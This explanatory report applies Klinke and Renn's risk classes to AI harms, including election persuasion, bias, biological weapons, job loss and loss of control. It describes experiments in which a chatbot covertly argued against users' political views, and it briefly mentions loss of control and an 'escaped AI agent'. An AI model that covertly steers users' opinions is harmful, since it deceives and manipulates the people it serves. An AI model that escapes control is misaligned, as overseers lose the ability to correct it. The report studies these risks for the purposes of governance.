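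AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

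Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

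Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

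Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. Covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer attitude scale, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero, and the open effect was about ten times as large.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. This low exposure explains only part of the covert chatbot's smaller effect. Among people who did encounter the subject, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.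 Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of open persuasion, because the researchers measured it right after the conversation. If the effect faded as fast as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 3 of the 21 points would remain several months later.

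### Why a shift in an experiment may not change votes

Experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation with AI, but most voters never have one. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. People who raise politics tend to have firm views already. Opposing campaigns can use the same tools and cancel out each other's gains. Someone who changes their mind about one policy may also still vote for the same party.

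The number of people a chatbot reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. In a hypothetical state with a million voters, a campaign might get 20,000 of them to have a long conversation with its chatbot. If that raises support for its candidate by 13 points, the campaign gains 2,600 supporters, but only about 370 remain if six-sevenths of the effect fades before the election. If a company covertly steers a chatbot that 500,000 of the voters use, and moves them by 1 point, that produces 5,000 votes.

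The second calculation probably overstates what a company could do. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have fixed opinions, and their 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could also train it to be more persuasive. They accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

Even a small average effect can do serious damage in a close election, where five thousand votes could decide who governs.

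### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI-made advertisements differ in that viewers don't need to start a conversation. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting them in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies they spent about $62,000 at most in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

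The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 33 AI-generated ads by May, 48% of which carried a disclaimer about the use of AI (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By October it had counted 220 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

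The true totals are probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers find these ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI. They are most likely to miss realistic, unlabeled fakes, so the reported share of ads that don't disclose their use of AI may also be too low.

The spending shows that campaigns find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI changes votes. The count includes ads that used AI for only part of the video, and AI may simply have replaced a film crew. Velez and colleagues compare their small covert effect with the effect of ordinary campaign ads on how voters see a candidate, which earlier experiments also found to be small.

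### Whether the risk belonged in Medusa

Changing votes and weakening trust are separate kinds of damage, and the published criteria give them different scores:

| Criterion | Changed votes | Lost trust |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Small on average, high if a close result changes | Unknown, high if many people reject a fair result |
| Probability of occurrence | Uncertain | Uncertain, since trust is falling for several reasons |
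| Incertitude | High | Very high |
| Ubiquity | One electorate at a time, but possible in most democracies | Wherever people hear about fakes |
| Persistency | Months for opinions, years for a term of office | Possibly many years |
| Reversibility | Partly, at the next election | Slow and difficult |
| Delay effect | Short | Gradual |
| Violation of equity | High: campaigns gain and voters bear the risk | High: honest candidates lose credibility too |
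| Potential of mobilization | High | High |

Before the 2024 elections, the risk did not meet the definition of Medusa, because many experts were as worried as the public. Pythia would have fit better, because people could clearly make convincing fakes but nobody knew how many voters the fakes would mislead. Medusa became a reasonable choice only after the elections, when reviewers had looked for the feared damage and found little.

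By the end of 2026, Pythia is again the better fit for open persuasion and fake videos, because the experiments establish that AI can change minds but nobody has a good estimate of how many votes it changes in a real campaign. Medusa remains the main alternative. It is most convincing for covert persuasion through ordinary chatbots, where Velez and colleagues found a small effect even under favourable conditions.

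### When fear itself does damage

Klinke and Renn recognise that fear of a Medusa risk can cause stress, anxiety and physical symptoms. Fear of an electromagnetic field doesn't make the field stronger, but fear of election fakes can cause part of the damage people are afraid of, because an election works only if the losers accept the result, and this fear can lead them to reject it.

For example, a voter might see 100 political clips, 95 real and five fake. If she believes them all, she makes five mistakes. After repeated warnings, she rejects four of the fakes but also 20 of the real clips, so she now makes 21 mistakes. A politician can also exploit her suspicion by calling a genuine recording a fake. Both problems can arise even if no fake changes a vote.

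In AP-NORC polling, 30% of Americans found it easy in 2026 to know whether information about the coming election was true, down from 38% in 2024. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information on elections and politics fell from 22% to 13%. Nobody has shown that AI caused these changes. The presidency also changed parties between the polls, and trust in federal agencies fell sharply among Democrats and rose among Republicans.

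Misinformation and distrust can also endanger election officials and affect whether people vote. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that part of this is related to AI. *Election Concerns Run High Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Maese and Jones, 2026) suggests that worries about elections in general may keep some people from voting and make others more determined to vote.

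The nine criteria treat public mobilization as a reaction to a risk. With AI persuasion and fake media in elections, mobilization also helps cause the damage, so an assessor who scores the physical or political harm first and the public's fear separately will underestimate the harm.

### Whether the class lets officials dismiss concern

Critics of the Medusa class can object that officials could use it to dismiss any inconvenient worry, such as complaints about biased decisions, as a misunderstanding. Some public distrust of AI is well founded, including that of Americans who told AP-NORC that chatbots were their least trusted source on government. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that when the think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies, it received misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, including invented scandals and wrong election dates.

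People can also object to deception even if it fails, so research on the size of its effect won't resolve these objections. A candidate whose face appears in a fake confession has a complaint whether or not she wins, and voters may feel that a company has no right to steer them in secret.

Klinke and Renn would not defend an official who ignored these objections. Renn and Klinke (2016) again insist in *Risk Perception and Its Impacts on Risk Governance* that moral standards count as well as evidence. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) add in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that experts can miss harms outside their own experience. They propose using news coverage from many countries to find such harms, although they found that the risks an outlet reports vary with its political leaning. Heavy coverage is a reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk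 is.

The objection is therefore stronger against the class's name and definition than against the advice attached to it. Once officials have decided that the public is mistaken, they can easily end up using a consultation to correct people.

### Labels, bans and the courts

Klinke and Renn's advice for Medusa risks includes two-way communication and informed consent. Most American states have chosen labels. A label supports informed consent, because viewers learn that AI made what they are watching, but it gives them no way to reply or influence the rules.

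Labels also have mixed effects. In an experiment by the foundation of the political consultants' association AAPC, researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, voters distrusted the labelled videos significantly more. This helps against fakes, but a campaign that honestly labels a harmless use of AI also loses trust, which a dishonest rival avoids. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found written arguments no less persuasive when people knew that AI had produced them.

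Enforcement often comes after the vote, when a fine can deter future candidates but can't change the result. In July 2026, Oregon was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood had broken its disclosure law with a series of AI videos, but OPB (2026) reports that he had already lost his primary.

Some states ban certain fakes outright. Texas prohibits political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact describes six ads that used AI-generated content to mock the Senate candidate James Talarico almost six months before the vote, outside that period. A longer ban would cover more fakes but also restrict more political speech.

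American courts have made bans difficult. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws after a challenge that began with a parody video of Kamala Harris. He held that one law, a ban on deceptive AI content around elections, violated freedom of speech. He held that the other, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with federal protection for platforms that host users' posts. In an earlier ruling, he had called the ban "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and favoured answering false speech with more speech.

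That reasoning is close to Klinke and Renn's advice on communication, but it limits what a regulator can do if the risk belongs in their Pythia class. A precautionary regulator would act before harm is proven, but an American government usually has to justify restricting political speech before doing so. The European Union has more room to regulate. Its AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to publish a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art.

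Independent audits would suit both classes. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could regularly ask the same questions and look for a political shift. The auditors would need public trust, which the federal government largely lacks on this subject. Local election officials might do better as messengers. In a Marist Poll, 66% of Americans were confident that their state or local government would run a fair election, though that was down from 76% in October 2024.

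### Experts without a stable baseline

Officials put a risk in the Medusa class by comparing public fear with what experts know. The comparison works for electromagnetic fields because a field of a given strength has the same effects every year, so the experts' estimate becomes firmer as studies accumulate.

Expert opinion on AI in elections has changed direction several times in about three years. Before the 2024 elections, experts warned of a flood of fakes, but reviews afterwards found little effect. In 2026, one group of researchers showed that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, and another showed that covert persuasion in ordinary use did very little. These two findings are compatible, but an official who had read only one of the papers could conclude either that the public was too worried or that it wasn't, depending on which paper it was.

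AI's influence on elections also keeps changing as companies replace their models, campaigns learn to use them, and people's habits shift. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who use chatbots for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. An estimate that is correct for one election may therefore be wrong by the next.

It also matters which experts an official asks. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This gap may not be the disagreement between experts and the public that the Medusa class requires, because people who work on AI may know little about voters, and someone can expect AI to do good overall and still expect it to harm elections.

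Reassurance based on an outdated estimate could undermine voters' confidence. An official who said in early 2025 that AI fakes had barely mattered in 2024 would have been right, but voters who then saw the ads of 2026 might not have believed the next announcement. A safer message would state the date of the evidence and what it covers. Officials could also repeat the assessment before each election and, as Velez and colleagues recommend, measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how persuasive it is.

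## Whether the classes lead to different rules, and which assumptions fail

The table compares the seven AI harms. The classes are interpretations of the published criteria, and the rules are those in force in early December 2026.

| Harm | Class | Strongest rival | First measure for the class | Actual rule | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | Normal area, or Cyclops for a fault across a whole fleet | Damocles, for the fleet fault | Routine law, plus finding out how likely a fleet fault is | Permits, crash reports, recalls, California's freeway ban | Accidents are independent |
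| Biased decisions | Pythia, until an audit measures the gap | Normal area | Strict precaution, such as small trials | Discrimination law, audits in New York City, EU duties from December 2027 | Assessors can judge each decision separately |
| AI help with biological weapons | Cyclops | Pythia | Find out the probability | Mostly voluntary safeguards and DNA screening | The frequency is stable enough to measure |
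| Hacking with open-weight models | Pandora | Pythia | Develop substitutes | No ban on publishing weights | The damage itself persists |
| Lasting loss of control | Pandora | Pythia | Develop safer kinds of AI | Company pauses and containment, with bills pending in Congress | Measuring a hazard doesn't change it |
| Job loss | Pythia | Medusa | Strict precaution | Unemployment insurance and retraining funds | People agree on what counts as damage |
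| AI persuasion and fakes in elections | Pythia | Medusa | Strict precaution | Labels in many American states, bans in some | Experts have a stable estimate to set against public fear |

Five of the seven AI harms belong in Pythia or Pandora, the classes for risks without good figures for either probability or damage. Only seven of the Council's 21 risks were in those two classes. The seven harms aren't a random sample, but a new technology that keeps changing is likely to have a high share of poorly understood risks.

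The rules for driverless cars come closest to the recommended measures. The rules for job loss are furthest from them, since unemployment insurance compensates some workers but does not limit how companies replace them.

### How far the first measures differ

The first priorities differ clearly between classes, but emergency plans, research and liability appear in most classes. An agency with plenty of money would therefore do many of the same things whichever class it chose.

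WBGU's *Welt im Wandel* also recommends measures that don't depend on a risk's class: worldwide alignment of liability law, environmental liability funds, a United Nations panel to assess risks, and steps to make societies less vulnerable.

The class matters more when money is short. An agency with $2 million a year for biological risks could pay for one laboratory trial like the one in 2025, or hire a few inspectors to check DNA suppliers. It would have more reason to choose the trial if it classed the risk as Cyclops, and the inspectors if it classed the risk as Pythia.

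The choice of class matters most when the recommended measures conflict. A government can hardly reassure voters that fake videos do little harm while it bans them, so it has to choose between Medusa and Pythia. With biological weapons, confusing Cyclops with Pythia matters less, because trials and safeguards can go ahead together.

The class also affects who takes part in the decision. For Damocles and Cyclops, Klinke and Renn recommend that experts discuss the facts. For Pythia and Pandora, they add stakeholders and public interest groups, who help decide how much caution is justified given its drawbacks. They reserve direct participation by citizens for Cassandra and Medusa, where the dispute is about values and fairness. This scheme fits job loss badly, because job loss is a Pythia risk but much of the dispute about it is over who should gain and who should lose.

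### Changing one answer at a time

One way to test the assignments is to change a single answer in the decision tree and leave the others alone.

| Harm | Changed answer | New result | Who might give that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault across a driverless fleet | Tests show that the fault is very unlikely | Damocles | Hardly anyone, after five recalls in a year |
| Biased decisions | Each decision counts separately | Normal area | An assessor who follows the tree literally |
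| AI help with biological weapons | The damage is as uncertain as the probability | Pythia | Anyone who expects AI to design new viruses soon |
| Hacking with open-weight models | Pandora excludes causes that are already proven | Pythia | A strict reader of the definition |
| Lasting loss of control | Too little is known to classify it | Unknown risk | Narayanan and Kapoor, by implication |
| Job loss | Experts see little damage | Medusa | An economist who relies on national totals |
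| AI persuasion and fakes in elections | Experts see little damage | Medusa | Someone who gives most weight to the covert-persuasion experiment |

All seven results change, but changing a decisive answer always changes the result of a decision tree. The change matters only if an informed person would give the other answer. A reasonable person could defend the other answer for six of the seven AI harms. Moving the hypothetical dam from Damocles to Pythia, by contrast, would require someone to deny that engineers know where the water would go.

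Five of the changes lead to milder advice, and only the one for biological weapons clearly leads to stricter advice. An agency under pressure from industry could therefore usually find a respectable reason for a milder rule.

The order of the tests also matters when a risk fits two classes, because the first test applied decides the class. Covert persuasion by chatbots, for example, fits both Medusa and Pythia. The Council's tree has no fixed order.

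### Moving the thresholds

Klinke and Renn give no figure for "high" damage, so an assessor might use California's threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion) or the one in OpenAI's policy (thousands of casualties, or hundreds of billions of dollars).

An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people is far above both thresholds. A cyberattack as costly as NotPetya, at about $10 billion, is above California's threshold and below OpenAI's. A fleet-wide software fault that causes 400 injury crashes at once also falls between the two, provided that more than one crash in eight seriously hurts somebody. By OpenAI's figures, the software fault would no longer fit the Cyclops class or any of the other five, because none of the six classes covers modest damage with an uncertain probability.

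*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probability threshold can matter. It reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

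On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. In that scenario, a regulator could single out five risks by setting the threshold at 10%, but a 5% threshold would not distinguish among the 24.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. If the Council's scheme did the same, 18 of the 24 risks would fall in the area where the usual response is a ban, and the choice among most of the six classes would hardly matter.

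But their top level combines very unequal outcomes. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, a million deaths amount to $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests because estimates of current damage already exceeded that amount, so some familiar harms would have counted as catastrophes.

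### Whether assessors would agree

Nobody appears to have had several assessors independently sort the same AI harms into the six classes, so there is no direct measure of how often they would agree. The survey provides indirect evidence. Its experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own, which should have helped them agree.

The experts agreed mainly at the extremes when they rated how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, they disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks without a track record, such as misalignment and the concentration of power. The typology depends heavily on that kind of judgment, because an assessor choosing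 between Cyclops and Pythia has to decide how well anyone knows the worst case.

The five most severe risks are nearly tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 27% included it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure and twentieth by severity. The experts may worry more than their colleagues, since some volunteered for the survey and all rated the severity of risks in their own specialities.

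Labels such as "high" and "low" can mislead even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a label for probability with a label for damage. Suppose a grid counts a probability as high from 1% a year and damage as high from 1,000 deaths:

| Hazard | Annual probability | Deaths if it happens | Labels | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
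| A | 0.9% | 900,000 | Low probability, high damage | 8,100 |
| B | 2% | 1,100 | High probability, high damage | 22 |

The grid ranks B above A, although A's expected harm is almost 370 times as large. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They do worst when probability falls as damage rises, and can then be less accurate than ranking the hazards at random. Klinke and Renn noticed this inverse relation between probability and damage among technologies.

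The Council's scheme avoids some of these errors because assessors score the reliability of each estimate separately and the classes don't rank risks by size. If the 0.9% is well supported, hazard A is a Damocles risk, and the advice is to reduce those 900,000 deaths first. The division into normal, intermediate and intolerable areas is more prone to these errors, because it does rank risks and often relies on similar labels.

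### One model behind many risks

The Council classified particular paths from cause to damage. This works for a dam, because nearly all of its danger comes from one kind of event. A general-purpose AI model can screen job applicants, find software flaws, explain virology and argue about politics, so it can contribute to most of the harms in the first table. Some older products raise the same difficulty, such as chlorine, which disinfects drinking water and has also been used as a weapon, but few have as many uses as a general-purpose model.

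Assessing each risk separately can lead to the wrong decision about a model. Suppose a model brings benefits worth €12 million a year and causes three harms of €6 million each, through fraud, biased decisions and bad medical advice. If three teams each compare one harm with the full benefit, all three approve the model, even though its total harm of €18 million exceeds its benefits.

The teams could also reject a worthwhile safeguard. If a filter costs €5 million a year and halves all three harms, each team sees a saving of only €3 million, although the total saving is €9 million. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards on a model, such as filters and better security for its weights, can reduce many risks at once.

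A rule that reduces one risk can make another worse. Keeping a model's weights private limits its use for hacking and for developing biological weapons, but it also gives a few companies more power and makes it harder for outsiders to study how the model influences voters. A regulator who classified each risk correctly would still not know how to weigh these effects.

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the EU's separate category for general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. Yet the example of the three teams is a good argument for separate rules, because the total harm can't be seen by looking at any single use.

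A better criticism is that the EU's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) note that the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Large-scale discrimination and invented facts could both destabilise institutions, but they may not qualify because less advanced models cause them too.

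### Harms to rights have no natural unit

The Council measured damage in natural units such as deaths or money. Food regulators have similar measures. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, notes that European meat inspection relies on whether bacteria such as salmonella are present. No laboratory test measures a loss of dignity or privacy. Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" regulation, and argues that some harms from AI are uncertainties nobody can calculate and that any definition of risk favours some people's interests over others'.

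*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) also traces the main difficulties to the kind of harm, because regulators have to protect fundamental rights as well as health and property.

Kusche discusses an attempt to make such values measurable. A group led by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the engineering association VDE proposed translating each value into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into things people can observe. The group admitted that logic alone can't produce these steps and that people have to argue about them.

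For privacy, the final measure might be the number of days an employer keeps job applications. An employer who cut this from 90 days to 30 would score better, but an applicant whose file leaked on the second day would be no better off. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the measure captures what matters about privacy.

With nuclear power, experts could at least try to estimate the chance of an accident before politicians decided whether to accept it. The two steps are harder to separate when the damage is to rights. Anyone who rates a loss of privacy as worse than a wrongful job rejection has already made a value judgment. The AI Act leaves part of this work to bodies that write technical standards and have little experience with fundamental rights. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI about assessing these risks, and its report *Assessing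 high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

The lack of a common unit is less of a problem for the Council's scheme than for the simple formula. Assessors score each criterion separately, so they can call a violation of rights severe without converting it into deaths. Courts also weigh one right against another without a common unit. But nobody can multiply such a judgment by a probability, and the Council uses the product of severity and probability to help decide whether a risk is intolerable.

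### Models change faster than their classification

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues report that more efficient training methods cast doubt on this threshold before the EU had properly applied it. A small model built into a power grid might escape the Act's stricter rules, while a large model with few users would face them.

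Expert surveys also go out of date. The survey by Saeri and colleagues was published in June 2026, nine months after its first round. AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed models in hacking by four to seven months. At that lag, nine months was enough time for open-weight models to reach the level of the closed models the experts had known.

Klinke and Renn have a good answer to this criticism because they treat every class as provisional. A regulator who finds a class outdated can change it without abandoning the scheme.

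Regular review still leaves a delay. If an assessment takes nine months and the next one begins as soon as it ends, the class in force is based on evidence between nine and 18 months old. That is fine for a dam, but if a new leading AI model comes out every four months, the evidence is two to four models behind.

Review is also harder for AI than for the persistent chemical in Klinke and Renn's example. The chemical stays the same, so each study adds to the last, but a new AI model can make earlier studies less relevant. For example, years of research could establish how much damage known viruses would do, and then a model that designs new viruses could move the risk from Cyclops back to Pythia.

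Regulators could reduce the delay by tying reviews to events as well as dates. An agency could reopen a classification whenever a model passed a specified test or an agent caused a serious incident. It could also agree in advance on the rules for the class a risk is most likely to enter next, so that reclassification wouldn't start another long negotiation. This would work only if companies reported test results and incidents promptly, but OpenAI discovered several of its incidents months late.

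### How harms spread between systems

Klinke and Renn applied their scheme to systemic risks in 2006. They described these risks as typically complex, uncertain and ambiguous, with "ripple effects" that carry harm into other fields or countries. They asked assessors to study the links between risks and to combine data from different sources. But they kept the six classes and most of the strategies, so an assessor still classifies one risk at a time.

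Assessing each sector separately can miss risks that spread from one to another. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, warns that the failure of an AI system in a power grid or telephone network could paralyse digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis. Someone assessing the grid alone might expect only a few hours without electricity, while a review of the banks alone might turn up no problems.

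Similar models can also make separate institutions behave alike. If one bank's model recommends selling shares when prices fall by 5%, its sales may hardly affect the market. If most banks use a similar model, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. Cecchetti and colleagues think current AI rules, which focus on protecting individuals and sheltering firms from legal liability, may not do enough about such effects. They recommend stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and changes to the financial reserves banks must hold.

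Hacker and colleagues offer a way to look for combined risks by distinguishing failures of one widely used model, simultaneous failures of several models, models built into large online platforms, and models built into institutions such as the police. They also count collective harm, which is greater than the sum of the harms to individuals. For example, one court ruling that relies on an invented case harms the parties, but thousands of such rulings could make everyone trust the courts less. None of the Council's nine criteria directly measures collective harm.

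Links between the surveyed risks can greatly change the overall chance of a catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 10%. Scoring the risks one by one can't determine this combined probability. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate it and warn readers not to infer a high one, since catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

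### Rules for harms nobody can foresee

*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati) divides risk into three components. The hazard is the source of harm, exposure is the people and property it could reach, and vulnerability is how easily they would be harmed. No one can stop an earthquake, but a city can reduce exposure by keeping people out of the most dangerous districts and reduce vulnerability by strengthening its buildings.

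AI systems can be risky because of any of these components. A system that controls traffic is dangerous because a malfunction could kill, a recommendation system because so many people use it, and a care robot because its users are frail. The Council's criteria combine most of these differences into one criterion, extent of damage. Separating them makes it easier to see what a regulator could change.

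Zanotti and colleagues argue that all three components are very hard to estimate for general-purpose AI because people keep finding new uses for it. Developers could predict that someone would use a model to write malicious software, but before release they had no clear way to estimate how likely that was.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, goes further and concludes that risk management can't prevent harm nobody can foresee, so society will have to accept some harm while it learns about generative AI. Howell prefers rules for specific uses, with redress and insurance for people who are harmed.

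This criticism is more damaging to rules that presume known outcomes than to the Council's scheme, which has two classes for poorly understood risks and separate advice for unknown risks. Howell's remedy works well for driverless-car crashes and could help rejected job applicants if someone discovers the bias. Like liability, the remedy would do little about an epidemic or a permanent loss of control.

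For many unforeseen harms, reducing vulnerability is more promising. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is protected whether the cause is a faulty update, an escaped AI agent or criminals, and it can start preparing before anyone has classified the risk.
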